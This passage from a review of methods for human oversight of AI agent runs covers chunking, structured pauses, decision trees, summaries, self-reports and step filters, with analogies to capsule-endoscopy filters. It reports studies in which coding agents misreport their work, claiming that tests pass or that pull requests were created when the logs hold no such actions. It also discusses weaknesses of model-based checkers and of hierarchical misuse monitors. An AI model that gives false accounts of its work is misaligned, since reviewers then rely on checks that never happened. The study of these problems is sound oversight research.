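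The same reasoning applies to agent runs. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds to get oriented in each piece, reviewing a run of 59 actions one at a time means spending almost 15 minutes just getting oriented. With six actions to a piece, there are ten pieces and that time falls to two and a half minutes. The pieces should be larger than for robot clips, because two seconds of video can show whether a robot is falling over, but a reviewer may need several minutes of an agent run to see why an action was wrong.

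Education researchers face a similar choice when they rate lessons. Some divide a 40-minute lesson into two 20-minute segments and rate each, while others rate the whole lesson once. They want high reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between teachers. In *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, Ho and Kane examined school staff's ratings of lessons on video. According to SURN's *Classroom Observations*, a page from a training programme for school principals, they looked at combinations of observations that reach a reliability of at least 0.65.

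A standard formula shows why combinations help. If one observation has reliability r, the average of k comparable observations with independent errors has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one observation has a reliability of 0.35, two reach 0.52, three reach 0.62 and four reach 0.68. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Four consecutive quarters of one lesson share a topic, class and observer, so they give a less reliable result than four separate lessons with different observers.

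For agents, this supports watching short pieces of many runs to judge how careful an agent generally is, but not judging a single run from a short piece. A reviewer who picks three of the museum run's twelve steps at random has only a one in four chance of seeing the click on Friday.

### Stopping to ask fixed questions

A pause is more useful if the reviewer has something to do during it. The US Army developed the after-action review to discuss training exercises afterwards. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for AI agents. A facilitator first explains the rules of the task and the agent's goal. Then, for each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and the reviewer describes what happened, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

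In the experiment, 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course watched a sped-up replay of a game that an AI agent lost. The game allowed up to 40 rounds of decisions, and the replay stopped at rounds 8 and 15. At each stop, participants predicted the agent's next move, watched it, and then searched a diagram of the agent's reasoning for faults. The diagram showed possible moves and what the agent expected to follow from them, and it contained five known faults at each stop. In one, the agent expected its opponent to have two soldiers of one type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round.

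Everyone described what the agent had just done. The after-action group also explained why they thought it did that and what they would change. For each problem they reported, they answered similar questions and could add a label. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

| | With after-action review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
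| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

The after-action group found almost three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues also write that its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely they were. A larger share of the group's reports was also correct, so greater readiness to complain can't easily explain the result. Most reports in both groups matched none of the known faults, although some may have described real weaknesses missing from the researchers' list.

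The after-action group also spent more time at both stops, so some of the gain may come from longer searching. The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the labels and the rule about finishing a row. It also didn't test where to stop. Both groups stopped at the same two rounds, which the researchers had chosen for the faults they contained, and someone reviewing a real run doesn't know where the faults are.

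Even so, this is some of the best evidence for structured pauses, because Khanna and colleagues counted faults instead of asking people how well they understood the agent. The questions also fit the museum run well. A reviewer who stops after step 6 and has to write down the day the user wanted and the day the agent selected can hardly miss the difference.

### Going back and trying again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers test where an error began. It is built for teams of agents that send each other messages. A developer can step through the run one message at a time, return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. An overview shows the run as a column of coloured rectangles, one per message, and each new attempt adds another column.

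In the museum run, a developer could return to step 6, replace Friday with Saturday and run the rest again. If the agent still guessed the youth price at two thirds of the adult price, the new total would be $74.67 instead of the correct $76. From the remaining $1.33 error, the developer could tell that the agent had made a second mistake, unrelated to the day.

Six people with computer science backgrounds looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a simpler version without resets or the overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, though five of the six preferred the full version. They had 15 minutes for each run and read for about ten before editing anything. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages, with logs of 6,368 and 7,230 words. Reading the full logs at 250 words a minute would take 25 and 29 minutes, so lack of reading time may have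 limited people with both versions.

Eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, but participants said editing messages helped them understand why the agents failed. Epperson and colleagues therefore provide evidence that developers value being able to go back, but not that going back helps them find more errors.

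### A tree of decisions

Atlas, the workspace for long research runs, comes closest to cutting by decision. It shows the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent, and branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, why, and how the step was meant to serve the goal. Reviewers can also go through the turns one by one in their original order.

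Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who had each submitted two research questions. The agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. The resulting trees averaged only 16 turns, plus 22 directions the agent had put off and 6 it had ruled out. Participants had about 20 minutes to review each run. They reviewed one in Atlas and the other in a workspace with a chat window and a file viewer.

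All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, giving it a median rating of 6.0, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. Median workload was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 20. The text in the chat window also mentioned the directions the agent had not pursued, but participants had trouble finding them there. The arrangement of the information therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, though each participant reviewed a different run in each workspace. Three participants found it easier to keep track of where they were in the ordinary workspace.

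Suh and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants found, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't show that people verify results more accurately with Atlas. This matters because a new display can make reviewers more confident in wrong answers they accept, as one did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Six of the participants used Atlas for their own work for a week, and one case was encouraging. A participant had gathered from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

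A tree like this is better suited to showing deliberate choices than slips. For the museum run, it might show that the agent chose the official website over a ticket reseller. But if the agent never noticed that it was choosing between Friday and Saturday, the tree would have no branch for that choice, and reviewers would still have to open the node and check the date.

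## Reading a summary instead of the run

Atlas shows a short card for each turn and keeps the full record behind it. Many reviewers look at much less. When a coding agent finishes, the developer sees its closing message and may never open the log if the message seems satisfactory.

A summary can come from the agent itself, from another model that reads the record afterwards, or from software that builds it in layers, so that each line opens into more detail. Here is how each might present the museum run:

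| Summary | What the reviewer reads | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "Tickets for your family on Saturday cost $64. I took the prices from the museum's official website." | The wrong day and the guessed price |
| Summary by another model | "The agent opened the ticket page, found no youth price, estimated one and added up $64 for Saturday." | The wrong day, if the model relied on the agent's reasoning instead of the log |
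| Layered summary | Four headings, such as "Choosing tickets", each of which opens into steps and screenshots | Nothing, but the reviewer sees Friday only after opening the right heading |

An agent summarizing its own run can't report a wrong click it never detected. Another model might detect the error, but it can also introduce its own mistakes. A layered summary keeps everything, but someone who reads only the headings is no better off than with an ordinary summary.

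### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a run the self-report covers. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions. A language model split each closing message into claims, such as "I edited the config file". Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model handled the claims the rules couldn't match.

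*Omission* is the share of actions that no claim matches. For a log L with |L| actions and a report R, it is

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|.

In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions.

The median report made four claims. Suppose an agent repairs a booking form in 59 actions, the median number, and writes, "I fixed the date check in the form. I added a test for it. All tests pass. I didn't touch the database." The first two claims each match an edit, and the third matches the command that ran the tests. The fourth matches no action because it is about something the agent didn't do. Omission, the share of actions that no claim matches, is 1 − 3/59, or 94.9%, which is also the median in the real data.

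Even if all four claims had matched an action, omission would still have been 93.2%. A claim such as "I updated all twelve test files" also counts for at most one action. So the high figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log.

Their other measure, *recoverability*, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions it implied, using six types such as reading, writing and executing. They then compared the list with the log using the F1 score, which for counts like these is normally

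F1 = 2 × (listed actions that match the log) / (actions listed + actions in the log).

For the booking form, the model would list two writes and one execution. All three match, so F1 is 6/62, or about 0.10. The average in the real sessions was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. That is generous, because F1 is also higher when the list contains nothing false. If every action on the list is right, a score of 0.20 means the list covers only about 11% of the log. The reader also learns that the agent edited something, but not necessarily which file.

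A report that omits details is also a weak warning sign. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code.

### Tests that never ran

A self-report should leave out most actions, because only a small part of a typical run bears on the result. Readers don't need to know about the thirty files an agent opened before it found the right one. A report that omits 95% of the actions may be well edited, so the omission figure doesn't show that self-reports mislead readers.

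The claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are more worrying. These are five of them (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that others can review):

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches in the test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
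| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated check, but none that creates a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a comment | Yes |

In the first three cases, the action that would make the claim true is missing from the log. A reader can't tell this from the report, because "All tests pass" looks the same whether or not any test ran. Some of these claims may have innocent explanations, such as a test run in an earlier session. But a developer who merges the code because of "All tests pass" is relying on a check that the log has no evidence of.

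The study can't say how common such claims are, because the method for counting them failed. The model that matched claims to actions also judged whether the log supported each claim. To test it, a person judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model was too lenient. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims the person rejected, and rejected only 7 of the 36 the person accepted.

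By the model's count, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure. The person's 63 out of 99 isn't an estimate for all claims either, because the sample left out those that the simple rules had settled. The failed test matters to anyone who hopes to fix unreliable self-reports by having another model check them, because this model could compare the claims with the session's actions and still approved most of the bad ones. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger model might do better, but a team would need to test that on its own logs.

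Developers' complaints also indicate how often agents misreport their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting the state of its work. Corrections and objections became less frequent overall, but the share involving misreporting grew. The sessions include most of those Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies aren't independent. The count also leaves out any false report that the developer believed.

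Studies of pull requests are more reassuring. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. They also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated how much had changed. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits.

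These studies compare a pull request's description with its code changes. Running a test doesn't change the code, so a pull request can count as consistent even if its description mentions tests the agent never ran. Self-reports may be fairly reliable about what the agent changed but less reliable about what it checked, which a reviewer can't see in the code.

### Back toward the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still write a report that fits the plan. To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. They compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of types that appears in two sequences in the same order, with or without gaps.

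*Divergence* is the share of the plan that is missing from the log in the planned order:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

The *repair index* is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. Two of the three planned actions appear in the log, so divergence is 0.33. The agent then reports that it edited the file and that the tests pass, which implies a write followed by an execution. Both actions are in the plan, but only the write is in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

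Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Reports were typically closer to the log when agents followed their plan exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed from it most.

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, and the repair index can't be positive. The highest value the index can reach grows with divergence. The formulas don't force reports to resemble an abandoned plan, so the drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

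Reviewers shouldn't take much comfort from a report that agrees with the plan, since the agent wrote both.

### When another model writes the summary

People who use AI models already read many summaries written by other models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text. To test how such summaries affect judgment, Palod and colleagues asked 125 participants, in five groups of 25, to judge an AI's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the questions themselves.

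| What participants saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and the full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| The answer and another model's summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points mean little. People who read the summary accepted fewer right answers than people who read the full reasoning, but nearly as many wrong ones. Shortening the text seems to have removed some of what helps people recognize a right answer, and it doesn't seem to have made errors much easier to spot.

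In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted right answers more often than people who saw only the answer, but not wrong ones. The figures therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides. A summary of the museum run could also give a reason for doubt, such as "The total includes a youth price that the agent did not find on the website." But the participants were reading about exam questions and had no log or screenshots to check, so the result may not apply to agent runs.

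*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared a summary with a step-by-step display of an agent's work. Sixteen people did one task with an agent that changed a spreadsheet and then summarized what it had done. They did another task with PISTA, which pauses at each important step, explains it, shows the formula and lets the user correct it. Sessions with PISTA revealed an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 in sessions with the summary. Participants completed about the same share of the work, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the summary.

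The gain is small, and the count for PISTA includes problems that the software flagged. Because PISTA also lets users ask questions and try alternatives, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the steps. One participant trusted PISTA more and so saw less need to check thoroughly, which could reduce the benefit.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on summaries of agent runs. They used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a browser, in three studies with twelve people each.

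In the first study, which included the trip to the aquarium, participants ran several tasks at once. Nine of the twelve complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to understand. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written explanation of the answer linked its statements to screenshots. A requirements list showed what had to be true for the answer to be right, ticked the requirements the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants could still open the full trace.

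| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements list | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The results for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. They are weak evidence for the requirements list, because each display came with different tasks and the flowchart may have had the harder ones. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. People spent over two minutes longer on each task with the requirements list, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

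The third study compared the plain trace with a display that added a requirements list, a list of assumptions and highlighted evidence. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful effect. The averages they report reveal how many answers of each kind people judged correctly:

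| | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the plain trace, although a study this small could have missed a modest improvement. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants judged the right answers better, two of which they had rejected with the plain trace. With the new display, they rejected wrong answers faster and felt more confident about the eleven wrong answers they failed to catch.

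The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, as the researchers suggest. They prepared the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. On the museum run, such a list would show a green tick beside "Prices for Saturday", and the reviewer would take it for the result of a check, although it only repeats what the agent wrote.

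### A reasonable process

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they would have followed a similar process.

Checking the process is useful because an unreasonable one is good evidence of an error. One participant correctly rejected a list of hikes recommended by parents because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But a reasonable process is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because agents often choose a sensible approach and then make a mistake in carrying it out. A summary, like a skimmed log, tends to keep the approach and drop the details, so the same summary could describe the museum run that produced $64 and one that arrived at the correct $76.

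Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that in a summary the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. An answer whose process looks reasonable then has a 54% chance of being right (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)), only slightly above the initial 50%. If reading the details exposes half of the wrong answers that looked reasonable in the summary, the chance for an answer that still looks reasonable rises to 70% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)).

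Visible evidence can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, many checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Someone reviewing the museum run this way would find that 24, 24, 16 and 0 add up to 64, but could still miss a mistake in another part of the run.

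A plan can be persuasive before the agent has done anything. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Plans that merely seemed plausible could easily lead them to misjudge how far to trust the agent.

People need the process to navigate the run, so hiding it isn't a good solution. Participants in the second study consulted the original trace eight times when they had the requirements list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the list broke up the context. In the third study, which put the list and the trace side by side, fewer people justified a mistaken verdict by saying the process was reasonable, but participants missed as many errors as with the plain trace.

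The assumptions were more promising. Participants in the second study praised them, and two used them to find errors. One participant ranked the requirements list first because it was the only display that showed what the agent could not find. On the museum run, a reviewer would learn more from the line "Youth price: not found, estimated at two thirds of the adult price" than from a description of the whole process. But that line would appear only if the agent, or another model, recognized the estimate as an assumption, and the list would still omit the click on Friday.

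### Summaries of summaries

Layered summaries are already used for far more material than one person could read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of its model Claude when it operates computers. One model call summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words), in a few hundred tokens. A second call combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern that cites typical interactions.

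The upper layer can reveal something that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button might come from someone testing a website, but thousands of them might come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. A reviewer of the museum run would need more detail. The summary "a family looking up ticket prices" is accurate and complete enough to detect misuse, but it wouldn't help the reviewer find the wrong day.

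The reports on whole patterns were harder to evaluate. Reviewers read the report first, and if they agreed that it suggested misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This works well for finding false alarms, since a harmless user's interactions will look harmless. But it can't reveal misuse that the report failed to mention, because nobody reads the interactions behind a report that suggests no misuse. To find out what its summaries miss, a team also has to read the original interactions behind some summaries that raise no suspicion. If 2% of those summaries leave out something important, the team will have to check about 50, on average, to find one.

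### From a claim to its evidence

A reviewer of a single run often wants to trace a claim in the final answer back to what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for this, which organizes the session into three layers. The bottom layer is a copy of the session's messages, commands and results. The middle layer groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and adds the files, tables and plots that the agent used or produced. The top layer groups the units into phases such as planning, inspecting and validating.

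Labelled links between the parts show, for example, that an action produces a file, a test checks a change, or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start at the claim "All tests pass", follow the links to the test run and open its output. If no test ran, the claim should have no links to a test run.

In one example, a coding agent added a function to a software library and ran its tests, which passed. It then checked how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run. The links in *LEDGER* show which run tested the main function and which tested the safeguard, so a reviewer can see how much each result covers.

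Software copies the bottom layer by fixed rules, but a model decides how to group the records and what supports what. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A model as lenient as the one that failed in the self-report study might link "All tests pass" to a text search in the test files. The claim would then look supported, and the reviewer would have to open the command to discover that it ran no tests. This is why Kim and colleagues keep the original records available. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions but did not test whether it helps people find errors.

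A newer tool, *Soei* (2026), stores a confidence value with every link that a model has inferred, along with the recorded events the link is based on. It also chains the records together cryptographically so that later changes can be detected, but an inferred link can still be wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. A link to the edit is enough to support "I edited the config file", but "The bug is fixed" needs a link to the action that verified it. If the log contains no such action, the display could mark the claim, so that reviewers can find unchecked claims without reading the whole log.

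On the museum run, a tool of this kind could expose the guessed youth price, because no page the agent visited contains the 16. It would probably not expose the wrong day, because the $24 did come from the museum's ticket page and the tool would correctly link it there. To find the error, the reviewer would have to open the screenshot and notice that the highlighted square is a Friday, and they would have little reason to look when the price already has a source.

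## Showing only the steps that matter

A filter uses a fixed rule or a model to select which of the original log entries and screenshots the reviewer sees, whereas a summary replaces the run with new text. On the museum run, a filter might keep the screenshot of the calendar and drop the cookie notice.

Filtering steps prevents some of the errors that summaries introduce. A filter can't invent a test run, because it shows only commands the agent executed. If it includes a screenshot of a calendar showing Friday, the reviewer sees Friday even if the agent reported another day. But a filter can remove a step the reviewer needed, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the remaining steps that anything is missing.

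### A quarter of the steps

To find out how much of a run a reviewer needs, Zhang and colleagues labelled every step of their 96 web runs by hand, which took two researchers about 20 hours. They counted a step as evidence if a reviewer would need it to trace or check the agent's answer, for example because it contained a search query, a selected date or a price. They did not count scrolling, blocked pages or failed attempts. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%) were evidence, about three per run. They also grouped consecutive steps at the same web address into pages, and 211 of the 497 pages (42%) contained evidence, or 2.2 per run.

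Their tool, HANSEL, makes this selection automatically. A language model receives the request, the agent's answer and the run divided into pages, and picks the pages that led to the answer. HANSEL then opens these pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, so that the same dates and search terms appear. On the museum run, the reviewer would see the ticket page with Friday selected, and could click Saturday to see the right price. But the pages are live, so if a price had changed since the run, the reviewer would see the new one.

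*Precision* is the share of selected pages that contain evidence, and *recall* is the share of all evidence pages that the filter selects. HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which 182 contained evidence, for a precision of 80.2%. It missed 29 evidence pages, for a recall of 86.3%. Missed pages are the more serious problem because they may contain the error, whereas an unnecessary page only adds a little review time.

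HANSEL also instructs the model to discard plans the agent abandoned. This keeps the selection short, but it favours evidence for the answer over evidence against it. Suppose the museum agent had first opened a price list that gave a Saturday price of $28, got stuck on a pop-up window and gone to the calendar instead. The price list would belong to an abandoned plan, so HANSEL would probably leave out the $28 price, even though it contradicts the answer.

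### Faster and more confident

Fourteen people tested HANSEL by each checking eight of an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They had five minutes per task and had to submit the correct answer, not just judge the agent's. They used HANSEL for four tasks and a chat window with the agent's answer and links to its sources for the other four. Both interfaces also included the full list of the agent's steps.

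| | HANSEL | Chat window with links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correctly answered tasks | 130 s | 168 s |
| Correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Correct overall | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

People were clearly faster with HANSEL. With the chat window, they often repeated the agent's work in their own browser. The difference in accuracy was four answers and was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show how much of the time saving came from the filter, because HANSEL's pages were also interactive and had the important passages highlighted.

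Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. On the museum run, such a reviewer would see that the agent had opened the calendar and picked a day, and would accept the answer without checking whether it was the right day.

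### What 86% recall means for a longer run

A recall of 86.3% sounds high, but a reviewer may need every piece of evidence from a run. If the filter keeps each evidence page with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all k of them is pᵏ:

| Evidence pages in the run | All kept at 86.3% recall | All kept at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 99% |
| 2.2 (the average) | 72% | 98% |
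| 5 | 48% | 95% |
| 10 | 23% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 82% |

The counts for the 96 web runs provide a check on this estimate. HANSEL missed 29 pages, in at most 29 runs, so it kept all the evidence in at least 67 of the 96 (70%). The calculation for runs with 20 evidence pages is much less certain, because it assumes that recall stays the same and that misses are independent.

Misses could easily cluster. If a website has an unusual layout, the model may misunderstand all of its pages. More runs would then keep all their evidence than the formula predicts, but the affected runs would lose a lot of it. Recall might also fall in longer runs, because the model has to select from more text. But long runs often contain the same fact on several pages, and losing one of those pages does no harm. Zhang and colleagues calculated recall over the pooled pages from all runs, so their figure doesn't show how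 much recall varied between runs.

### Filters for capsule recordings

Medical researchers have tested filters on much longer records, the recordings that capsule cameras make of the gut. One such filter, Express View, removes near-identical images and keeps those that look abnormal. *New Generation Express View* (Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on recordings from 126 patients. One clinician read the full recordings, and another read shortened versions containing about 5% of the images. The median reading time was 71 minutes for the full recordings and 13 minutes for the shortened ones.

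The researchers could analyse recordings from 122 patients. The full reading found lesions in 72 of them, and the shortened reading found lesions in 62 of those 72 (86%). Three experts then reviewed the ten patients whose lesions the shortened reading had missed. In seven, the lesion was in the shortened video and the reader had overlooked it. In two, the software had cut it from the video, and in one there was no relevant lesion. The shortened reading also found lesions in seven patients in whom the full reading had found none, and the experts confirmed all seven.

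With these corrections, clinicians identified 69 of the 78 patients with lesions when using the shortened video and 71 when using the full one. The paper reports that sensitivity rose to 97% after the expert review, but that figure measures how often the software kept a patient's lesion in the shortened video, whether or not the clinician noticed it.

*AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer filter on 133 patients at 14 European centres. The filter cut the average recording from 28,810 images to 1,199, and mean reading time fell from 33.7 minutes to 3.8. Clinicians found a possible source of bleeding in 73.7% of patients, up from 62.4%.

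The improvement may come partly from slower viewing. Clinicians watched the filtered recordings at 2 to 5 images a second instead of 10, and the software drew a box around each suspected lesion. They found 320 of 364 lesions in the filtered recordings, compared with 236 in the full recordings. Most of the additional lesions had an uncertain potential for bleeding. For lesions with a high potential for bleeding, the filtered and full recordings gave similar results (43.6% and 41.4% of patients).

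Clinicians missed 44 lesions when using the filter, but 42 of these were in the images they saw. The software had removed only two of the 364 lesions, which suggests a recall of 99.5%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the total includes only lesions found in at least one of the two readings, so a lesion that the software removed and the full reading missed would not be counted. A fairer test uses only the 236 lesions found in the full reading, of which the software kept 234, or 99.2%.

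### A hundred images, whatever the patient has

TOP100 filters more aggressively, always selecting the 100 images most likely to show a lesion, however many abnormal images the recording contains. Giordano, Escapa and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)*, tested it on 111 patients with recent visible bleeding. Median reading time fell from 23 minutes to 1.9, and the clinician found 76 of the 84 patients with a serious lesion (90.5%). The selected images of 35 patients showed no serious lesion, but eight of these patients had one. The researchers therefore recommend a full reading whenever TOP100 finds nothing.

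The tool did much worse in routine use. Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, compared it with the original clinical reports of 1,374 examinations at a hospital in Sheffield. These are the shares of affected patients or examinations in which readers using TOP100 identified each problem:

| Finding | Giordano and colleagues | Devanand and colleagues |
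|---|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 100% | 64% |
| Abnormal small blood vessels | 98% | 58% |
| Ulcers | 76% | 55% |
| Tumours | not reported | 20% |

The patients differed, since about half of the Sheffield examinations were for inflammatory bowel disease. But even among the Sheffield patients with visible bleeding, readers using TOP100 found active bleeding in only 73% of the examinations where it was present. The study doesn't show how many lesions the software left out and how many the reader overlooked. Giordano and colleagues suspect that TOP100 mainly detects red lesions, which would explain why ulcers and swollen veins were harder to find in their study. A team that adopts a filter for agent runs should test it on its own runs, separately for each kind of fault.

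### Marking instead of removing

A more cautious design keeps the whole recording and marks the suspicious parts. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians read 249 recordings, each with and without boxes around suspected lesions. They found 98.8% of lesions with the boxes and 86.4% without. Mean reading time fell only from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, because they still went through the whole video.

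The software drew about 1,470 boxes per recording, and 63% of them contained no lesion. The clinicians evidently dismissed these quickly, but they reported no lesions outside the boxes. They may have stopped looking carefully at the rest of the image, or the boxes may have covered nearly all the lesions. If reviewers of agent runs check only the marked steps, showing the whole run provides less protection than it seems to.

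Filtering may also work less well on agent runs than the medical results suggest. A lesion looks abnormal in itself, so software can learn to recognize it from thousands of examples. But an agent's step can be wrong only because of what the user asked, such as selecting Friday in a calendar when the user asked about Saturday, so a filter has to check the steps against the request in each run.

### Highlight reels

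Researchers studying game-playing agents have used the consequences of a choice to decide what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, made short video reels of agents playing a version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects points in a maze and avoids ghosts. They defined the importance I of a situation s as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

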